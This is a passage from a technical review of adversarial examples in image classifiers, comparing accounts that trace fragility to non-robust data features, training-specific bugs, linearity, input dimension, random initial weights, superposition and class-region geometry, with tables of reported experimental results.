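- It is **robustly useful** if the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least some γ > 0 when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input.
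- It is **useful but non-robust** if it meets the first condition but its worst-case average is negative.

In the task above, with d = 3,072 and changes of up to 2η, the features come out as follows:

| Feature | Average of y·f(x) | The same under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| One weak number | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average of the weak numbers, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

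The averaged feature predicts the label better than the first number does, and an attacker can turn it fully against the classifier.

Whether a feature is robust depends on how perturbations are measured. Ilyas and colleagues study two Gaussian classes and show that fragility arises when the data vary much less in some directions than in others, while the size of the attacker's perturbation is measured the same way in every direction. Suppose one coordinate has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The second separates the classes far better, so the most accurate classifier gives it 250 times the weight of the first. A step of about 0.1 along the second coordinate then moves a typical input across the boundary. Adversarial training in this model lowers the weight of low-variance coordinates by treating them as noisier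 than they are.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

These definitions would matter little if real images contained no such features. The central experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether they do:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image network, on a standard dataset in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class as the target.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class. They allowed an ℓ2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
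4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label. To a person, a picture of a cat now carries the label "deer".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so they labeled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine animal classes, with an ℓ2 limit of 3. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

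| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The Restricted ImageNet column is harder to interpret because 118 of the dataset's 203 categories are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each category.

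The new network learned to recognise real deer by training on pictures that show cats, so the perturbations in those pictures must have contained patterns that real deer pictures also contain. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks, which don't help to tell ordinary cats from deer.

The random version has a weakness, because a small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature without reversing it. When labels are random, even this slight change is informative, since nothing else in the image correlates with the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

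The next-class version avoids this problem. When an image of a cat is labelled "deer", its robust features still show a cat, so a network that relies on them will call real cats deer and score poorly on the test set. Ilyas and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network scored 43.7% on the true labels and only 16.2% on the shifted ones. They then rebuilt the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under such small perturbations. The network they trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible content.

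Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network acquires the first network's knowledge through the pictures and labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If it is copying features instead, those features must be useful on real images, which is what the experiment was meant to show.

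### Why one example fools several networks

Fragile features may also explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network fools another, as in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment on MNIST. Networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same predictive patterns, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern will affect every network that uses it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this account by training five architectures on the next-class pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

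A rival explanation is that the networks share biases from their training. They use similar layers, the same loss and the same kind of optimisation, so they may fail on the same inputs even where the data contain no useful pattern. Overlap in how networks store features is another proposed cause. Shared bias alone cannot explain why a network trained on relabelled pictures recognises real images. But the data may contain far more predictive patterns than any network uses, and training could determine which ones networks learn.

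*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained with and without labels. Adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between two networks of the same architecture when one had learned from labels and the other by contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. Since the training objective mattered more than the architecture, the data alone cannot determine what transfers.

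### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that many adversarial examples involve no useful feature. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design, each from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack pushed the target network towards the wrong class while pushing the other ten towards the correct one. This steers the perturbation away from any pattern the networks share.

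With changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10, the attack still fooled its target 98.6% of the time. But its examples made a freshly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment:

| Source of the altered images | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
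| Ordinary attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Attack that avoids shared patterns | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful from the second kind of perturbation and only learned to label cats as deer. The first row also qualifies the original result, because with this ℓ∞ attack the new network followed the visible content more often than the fragile patterns, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite with a small ℓ2 attack.

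He also built a task whose data, he argues, contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels are flipped. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 examples until it fitted nearly every label, including the flipped ones, failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fragility came from memorising label noise, the same source as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

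Nakkiran also argues that the formal definition is too weak to describe what is special about a dataset, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Any robust feature, such as one that measures how furry an image is, can be modified so that its value changes only on images that never occur naturally. The modified feature is just as useful on real images, but a small perturbation can now reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows similar constructions. Their experiment is stricter, because reversing such a contrived feature would leave the image's real furriness attached to the wrong label, and a network trained on the resulting images would then fail on ordinary ones.

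Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs. They claim only that useful but fragile features exist, so fixing every bug would leave some fragility. They also note that examples which neither transfer to other models nor provide useful training signal are consistent with their account of transfer.

### Learning without labels

Li and colleagues question whether fragile features should count as real. They argue that a feature that captures something about an image should also help under other training objectives. They extracted features from networks trained with labels to make one set of images containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. For the three methods without labels, they trained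 a linear classifier on the network's internal representation to see how much the network had learned about the classes.

They scored each set of features by dividing its accuracy by the accuracy from natural images and taking the lowest of the four results. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although non-robust features reached 0.645 when the network learned from labels. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

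This test sets a different standard from the original one, because a method that never sees labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. The pattern may still be predictive even if such a method misses it. But the finding counts against the idea that any learner would pick up these patterns from the same images, and it shifts part of the explanation from the data to the training objective.

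### Measuring which kind an attack finds

Nakkiran's attack produces bugs on purpose. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, wanted to know how many of the examples found by an ordinary attack are bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs and compared the result for the original image x with the result for the altered image x′:

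JS_Δ = JS(average output on x, average output on x′) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other four networks respond as if the image had changed class, while a value near 0 means that the perturbation affects only the network under attack, so it counts as a bug.

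The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that have a value below 0.10, for an ordinary network and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

| Largest change, in brightness steps | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
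| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful perturbations are thus mostly bugs, and larger ones mostly exploit features that the networks share. Bugs still exist when the limit is 8 steps, since that limit also allows perturbations of 1 step. Nakkiran's attack, which was designed to find bugs, found them for nearly every image at the 8-step limit. An ordinary attack exploits the shared features instead once the limit allows it to reverse them.

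The two kinds also respond differently to changes in training. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs, but the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. In a separate test, Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to altered images. The model still gave ordinary adversarial examples their false label 95% of the time. For examples made by Nakkiran's method, it did so only 4% of the time and usually returned to the correct label.

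They caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn much the same features. The four comparison networks also have the same architecture and training procedure as the target. The measure would therefore treat a bias common to all five as a feature of the data, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations of transfer.

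### Whether the cause is in the data or the learner

If fragile features cause fragility, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this using a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the robust network represented it almost exactly as it represented the training image. The altered picture should contain the features that the robust network uses and few others that correlate with the label. They trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

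| Training | Accuracy, no attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, altered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Engstrom and colleagues take the second row as a counterexample to any claim that a particular component, such as a type of layer or the optimiser, makes networks fragile regardless of the training data. The same components produced a partly robust network when the training images were changed.

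Later tests found less robustness of this kind. Crawford and colleagues tested a network trained on such pictures. It had 42% accuracy under attacks of 3 brightness steps, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. At 8 steps its accuracy was only 2%, compared with 62% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at 8 steps exploited shared features, so the network had apparently still learned fragile features from pictures meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features a network uses depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset.

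The third row of the table shows a far more robust classifier for the same images and perturbation, which rules out a task-level cause of the ordinary network's complete failure at 0.5. The view that data contain predictive but fragile patterns mainly supports a method-level cause, training for accuracy alone. This cause applies beyond neural networks, because in the task with one reliable number even the most accurate possible classifier is fragile. If this view is right, more data will not help unless the objective changes. Robust training should also need more images, because ignoring fragile features leaves less information in each one. That would explain some of the need for extra data that Schmidt and colleagues observed.

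The task itself may still limit how robust and accurate a classifier can be at the same time. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, no classifier can reach 99% on both. But Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and ordinary training still produces a fragile one. It is unknown which of these cases photographs resemble. The view also doesn't explain the bugs, which differ between networks trained on the same images with the same objective.

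## The argument that fragility comes from how networks are built and trained

Predictive but fragile patterns in the data cannot explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran fooled one network with perturbations designed to avoid anything that ten related networks responded to. Such errors must come from the network itself or from its training run. Method-level explanations attribute fragility to properties that nearly all neural networks share. Their units respond almost linearly, their weights start at random values, and gradient descent changes those weights only as much as it needs to fit the training images.

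### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fragile because they are too linear, not because they bend too sharply between training points, as researchers first suspected. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted input values to get a score. An attacker who can change every value by ε raises the score most by moving each value in the direction of its weight's sign. With n input values and weights of average size m, this raises the score by εmn.

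Suppose the input is a 224-by-224 colour image, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by one brightness step. If the attacker picks the sign of each change to lower the score, the score drops by 5.9. Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, that drop takes the classifier's confidence in the right label from 95% to 5%. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by 0.015. The chosen changes have √n times the effect of the random ones, where n is the number of values in the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard derived this factor for flat boundaries, and here it is 388.

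Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this type to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% after an attack that changed every pixel by 0.25, which people can see but easily read through. They then attacked a deeper network, trained on all ten digits, by treating it as if it were linear: they computed the slope of its loss at the original image and took one step of 0.25 per pixel. The network misclassified 89.4% of the images after this crude attack. When they varied the length of the step, the network's scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of lengths.

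"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses linearity to explain why one perturbation fools several networks. If every network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, its errors should resemble that classifier's errors. The paper tested this with adversarial examples made for a deeper network. When a linear classifier also got an example wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the deeper network 84.6% of the time. For a classifier whose units respond only near a stored point, the figure was 54.3%.

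However, linearity and high dimension are not enough to make a classifier fragile, because the evidence for the correct label also adds up over the inputs. In Nakkiran's task with all-black and all-white images, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, regardless of the number of pixels. A linear classifier is fragile only if it relies on many values whose individual signals are smaller than the change the attacker can make to each. The argument therefore explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that allow it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) add in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks, which suggests that the curvature of networks also matters.

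Goodfellow and colleagues did not think that networks have to be fragile. A network with enough hidden units can represent almost any function, including one that stays constant around each training point, but ordinary training does not require such a function. They also tried training networks with more strongly curved, quadratic units, but every one that curved enough to resist attacks had a high error rate even on its training images. (The quadratic network that learned the two spheres perfectly was helped by the task, whose true boundary is quadratic.) They concluded that networks that are easy to train are also easy to perturb, and that better optimisation methods might remove this trade-off.

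### Starting weights and the number of inputs

In the formula εmn, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the weights stay the same size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Designers choose the random starting weights so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. For a unit with d inputs, this means a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight is about 1/√d in size. An attack on d inputs then changes the unit's output in proportion to d/√d, or √d.

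The table shows the effect on a single unit with such weights. The images have medium brightness, so the unit's output has a typical size of about 0.5 at every resolution.

| Image | Input values | Change in output when every value moves by one brightness step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grey, 28 by 28 | 784 | 0.09 |
| Colour, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 0.17 |
| Colour, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 1.2 |

For the largest image, the smallest change an ordinary file can record is usually enough to reverse the sign of the output. Typical weights would have to shrink as fast as 1/d to keep the effect of an attack constant. With random weights that small, the unit's response to ordinary images would fade as the images grew.

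Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended this calculation from one unit to whole networks. A small ℓ∞ perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to each input value. They proved that before training, this sum grows as √d almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The result covers almost every feedforward architecture in use, including convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In their experiments, the growth with d persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large slopes more heavily.

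They think the fragility is more likely to come from the classifiers than from the images. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so image data do not spread out evenly over the extra dimensions as the task-level theorems require. They argue that higher resolution should, if anything, make an image easier to classify.

They also found that the slopes were much smaller on training images than on test images, which suggests that a network may behave on inputs away from its training data much as it did before training. When they continued training after the training loss had reached its minimum, accuracy on new images sometimes rose slightly while robustness fell sharply.

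### Networks with random weights

Several theorems describe untrained networks. The labels such a network assigns are meaningless, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input that receives a different label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) traces this line of work to Daniely and Shacham (2020), who studied random, fully connected ReLU networks. They showed that if the depth is fixed and each layer is narrower than the one before, nearly every input has an adversarial example at a distance of about 1/√d times the input's norm, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. Later proofs weakened the condition on the widths and by 2023 had removed it.

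Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same random weights at every position. Daniely proved in 2025 that they also have adversarial examples, but at a larger distance and without a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel brought the distance down to the same 1/√d and showed that a single gradient step finds the adversarial example with probability at least 95%. A slightly simpler version, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, has a short proof. Take a network with two classes, whose label is the sign of its output. With high probability over the random weights:

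1. The output at the original input is no larger than some constant a.
2. The slope of the output in its steepest direction is at least some constant C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout this region.
4. An attacker who follows the gradient over a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips.

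The constants depend on the architecture but not on the size of the image. The image's length grows in proportion to √d, so the perturbation becomes a smaller fraction of it as the image gets larger. The third step is the hardest to prove because it requires a limit on how much each random convolutional layer can amplify a change. Daniely and Mehalel obtain this limit by splitting the input into waves of different frequencies, which a convolutional layer processes separately. No proof could shorten the distance much, since even a single random linear unit needs a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length.

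For an image of medium brightness, a perturbation 1/√d as long as the image vector has an ℓ2 size of about 0.5 at every resolution. Ordinarily trained networks fail at a similar size. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to zero. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the theorems don't specify the constant factor, but it is what one would expect if ordinary training did little to change a network's initial fragility.

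The theorems cannot confirm this, because training changes both quantities in the proof. It makes the output on a typical image larger, which moves the boundary farther from the image, and it may make the slope steeper, which brings the boundary closer. An adversarially trained network starts from the same kind of random weights, yet in the same experiments it classified 70.9% of images correctly at 0.5. Random weights therefore make a network fragile at the start, but it does not have to stay fragile after training.

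The result for convolutional networks also applies more narrowly than its title suggests. It covers smooth units but not ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect it to hold for ReLU too. The number of layers must stay fixed as images grow. The number of channels, meaning values per position, may not increase much from layer to layer, and it must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, even in the input. Colour photographs don't meet this last condition, because they have three channels at any resolution.

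### A robust network that training does not choose

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on points that are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random points in a high-dimensional space are. They proved that a robust network exists for such data, but that gradient training converges to a fragile one.

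A simplified case shows how this can happen. Take m training points in d dimensions, with m no larger than d. Let every point have length √d, let all of them be exactly perpendicular, and put half in each class. Two quite different networks give an output of +1 on every positive point and −1 on every negative one:

- **Shared units.** One unit responds to all the positive points and another to all the negative points, and the network subtracts the negative unit's output from the positive unit's. The weights of the positive unit are the sum of the positive points divided by d.
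- **Separate units.** Every training point has its own unit, with a threshold that keeps the unit at zero until the input matches more than half of that point.

An attacker can fool the shared-unit network by taking a positive training point, subtracting a small multiple of every positive training point, and adding the same multiple of every negative one. With a multiple of 1/m, the positive unit's output falls from 1 to ½ and the negative unit's output rises from 0 to ½, which puts the input on the decision boundary. The perturbation's length is √(d/m), which is about 3% of the input's length when there are 1,000 training points. The same perturbation works on every positive training point.

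The network with separate units withstands any change to a training point that is less than half the point's length. Pushing the point slightly towards hundreds of negative points has no effect on the network, because none of the units for those negative points reaches its threshold.

Once a network fits its training data, further gradient training with the usual losses tends to lead to solutions that separate the classes with small weights. The shared units need much smaller total weights than the separate ones. The total can be measured by multiplying the length of each unit's input weights by the size of its output weight, then adding up the results. For 1,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, this gives about 0.8 for the shared units and about 36 for the separate ones, even without counting the separate units' thresholds. Vardi and colleagues attribute the fragility to this tendency towards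 small weights, which researchers often credit with helping networks generalise.

This is a very clear example of a method-level cause, since the same architecture can represent the robust solution. In the simplified case, the distance to the boundary shrinks as the number of training examples, m, grows, whereas in the learning-level models more examples make a classifier more robust. But the conditions are far from ordinary image classification. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another, and practical networks have many more than two layers.

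### Directions that the data never use

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space. An attacker can leave the surface in d − k directions. Training images contain no information about these directions, so a classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify points just off it.

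Gradient descent makes such errors likely because it leaves part of the starting weights unchanged. The gradient for a unit in the first layer is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace, every training step changes the weights only along that subspace, and the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value.

Consider a wide two-layer ReLU network with standard starting weights. If k is much smaller than d and training leaves the second layer's weights at about their starting size, the output has an estimated slope of about 0.7 in the steepest direction outside the subspace. If the output on an image is 1, a step of about 1.4 in that direction changes the network's answer. A medium-brightness CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, so the step is 5% of the image's length. For a 224-by-224 image, it is 0.7%.

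Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer networks are fragile in this way in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They also showed that networks become more robust in the unused directions if they start with smaller weights or if training penalises large weights. The penalty shrinks the leftover weights, and fitting the data does nothing to offset this. This part of the fragility should therefore be relatively easy to remove.

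#### Why training near the data is not enough

Adversarial training is meant to correct errors beside the surface by also training on points within a distance ε of each training image. A robust classifier has to be right at every point within ε of the surface, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much of this tube the training covers. Most of the tube's volume lies at nearly the full distance ε from the surface, where a ball of radius ε around a training image reaches only the points almost directly above that image.

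Their upper bound on the share of the tube that n such balls cover is approximately

n·(2π/(d − k))^(k/2)·ε^k/V,

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface. Take a surface with 20 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10, and suppose it is a flat cube with sides no longer than ε. Even then, balls around 50,000 training images cover less than 10⁻²² of the tube. An adversarially trained network has to generalise to nearly all of the tube from almost none of it. That may contribute to the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones.

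Some methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, generalise automatically in directions perpendicular to the data surface. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. When an attacker moves an input straight away from the surface, its distances to all nearby training points grow by similar amounts, so the closest point usually stays the closest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this classifier with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct answers only inside balls around the training points. For two parallel, flat, k-dimensional classes, the idealised method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points for the same robustness, or about 1,000 times as many when k = 20.

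The factor supports the view that fragility comes from the learning method, since the two methods learn from the same data. But nearest-neighbour classification is not a practical remedy, because the amount of data it needs also grows exponentially with k. For a flat 20-dimensional class with sides of length 10, a regular grid of training points needs about 10²⁷ points to put every point of the class within a distance of 1 from a training point.

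Unused directions also cannot explain all fragility. When Gilmer and colleagues attacked networks trained on two spheres, they kept every altered point on its own sphere and still found errors close to the original points.

### More features than dimensions

Fragility may also come from the way networks store information. Each layer represents its input as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. It can hold more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition, but activating one feature then partly activates or suppresses others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) argues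 that attackers can exploit the overlap by activating features in combinations that natural inputs do not produce.

For example, suppose the input measures the evidence for four classes, A to D, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to represent these four numbers with only two. It stores A and C as opposite directions along one axis, and B and D as opposite directions along the other. Its score for A is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D.

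| | A | B | C | D | Score for A | Score for B | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
| Altered | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 | B |

The correct label is still A by a wide margin, but changes of 0.03 made the network output B. A network that stored the four numbers separately would not output B until A and B had each moved by 0.10, at which point the correct label would also change.

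Stevinson and colleagues trained larger networks of this kind and attacked them with gradient descent. The directions of the resulting perturbations were close to those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They then added classes while keeping the width of the hidden layer fixed. The table gives accuracy under an attack of size 0.2.

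| Width of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The account also predicts when adversarial examples will transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different starting weights arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Correlations in the data can therefore make attacks transfer, even though compression inside the network creates the weakness.

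#### Evidence from image classifiers

In real networks, researchers do not know most of the features in advance, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They inserted a narrow layer just before it in a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. From the overlaps between class directions, they predicted how an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car, for example, would affect the scores of the other eight classes. The table compares this prediction with the results of actual attacks of up to 2 brightness steps. The accuracies come from a companion test of the same design.

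| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between prediction and attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects of an attack very well when the layer is narrow. Two other architectures showed the same trend, as did a transformer without a narrow layer when heavier penalties on its weights reduced the number of dimensions it effectively used from 29 to 6.

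The last column supports the explanation less. With a width of 10, the layer has a dimension for every class and the class directions barely overlap, yet the network is about as fragile as the others. The network with a width of 2 even keeps a slightly larger share of its original accuracy under attack, 20% compared with 15%. Stevinson and colleagues read the steady accuracy under attack, 11% to 14%, as a sign that low capacity does not cause the fragility, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did fall along with ordinary accuracy. But the same result also shows that overlap in the last layer determines which other classes an attack disturbs on the way, not how fragile these networks are.

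Overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not control, could still be important. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not necessary, and their small networks support that claim. They also found that the arrangement of the class directions differed from run to run when they started from a transformer already trained on 14 million images. If shared arrangements are the main reason attacks transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between the networks from those runs.

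### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They hypothesize that these manifolds have so many dimensions that they fill nearly the whole space of images. If so, every picture of a dog would lie close to the "cat" manifold.

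To sample a region, they start with an image of pure noise in which every value is uniformly random between 0 and 1. They change it by gradient steps until the network's confidence in the chosen class passes 90%. After collecting up to a million samples, they measure the variance λ along each of a set of perpendicular directions and calculate the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

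If the samples vary equally in r directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is r. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the photographs in a single class, it was about 10, and another method of estimating dimension gave about 20. On ImageNet, the network's ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar ratios on full-size images, and the result was the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

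They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. In those networks, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Samples from less robust networks looked like noise.

#### Whether the measurement shows a dimension

The measured participation ratio of 3,060 may reflect the starting noise more than the network. If the million noise images had never moved, their ratio would have been almost the same, at about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063. This is slightly below 3,072, the number of dimensions, because a finite sample never varies perfectly equally in all directions.

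Other results from Salvatore and colleagues indicate that the samples barely moved. The distance between the starting noise and the final sample shrank towards zero for the networks with the highest ratios, and the samples from ordinary networks had the flat frequency spectrum of pure noise. This agrees with an older experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, who gave noise images to a CIFAR-10 network and took one gradient step towards a chosen class. The network then assigned the image to that class 75% of the time on average.

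The starting point therefore matters a great deal. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the sampling starting from photographs of other classes and found a similar, slightly shorter distance to the region. If those samples also barely moved, their variance would be close to that of ordinary photographs, and the same calculation would assign the same region a very low dimension.

The correlation across the 18 networks has a similar weakness. In a robust network, a noise image has to move farther before the network becomes confident, and moving changes the participation ratio whatever the shape of the region. Suppose every sample keeps all its starting noise but also moves within a shared set of ten directions, by a mean squared distance of 100. The ratio drops from 3,063 to about 120, although the samples still vary in every direction. For the networks with the lowest ratios, Salvatore and colleagues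 measured squared distances of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two unrelated noise images. Part of the correlation between robustness and dimension may therefore be a correlation between robustness and distance, which is true almost by definition.

A strict definition of dimension would not distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. A network's confidence varies continuously with its input, so any image above the 90% threshold stays above it after a sufficiently small change in any direction. The region for every class therefore has all 3,072 dimensions. So does the set of images that a person would call a cat, because a cat with faint noise added is still a cat. The low figure for photographs reflects which pictures people take, and comparing it with the set of all images that a network accepts exaggerates the difference between the network's categories and a person's.

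The distances do not depend on this interpretation. In ordinary networks, the region for each class passes close to almost every noise image and to photographs of other classes. In robust networks, it lies farther away. These distances describe fragility on a large scale but do not explain its cause. Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become robust unless the dimension of their regions falls. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so the comparison cannot show whether a lower dimension makes a network robust or whether robust training lowers the measured dimension as a side effect. Repeating the measurement from several kinds of starting image would show how much of the result depends on the network rather than on the starting image.

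## Whether real images leave room for a robust classifier

More data or a better learning method can make image classifiers robust only if a robust classifier for photographs exists. The inevitability theorems rule one out only when the data are spread out. Other theorems describe data for which a robust classifier exists, and several groups have tried to measure how much room real image collections leave for one.

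### Robustness requires localized data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. Suppose all inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, far enough inside that no attack leaves the ball. Suppose also that a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, meaning that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can make it wrong on at most a share δ of inputs. The proof then has three steps:

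1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to this class.
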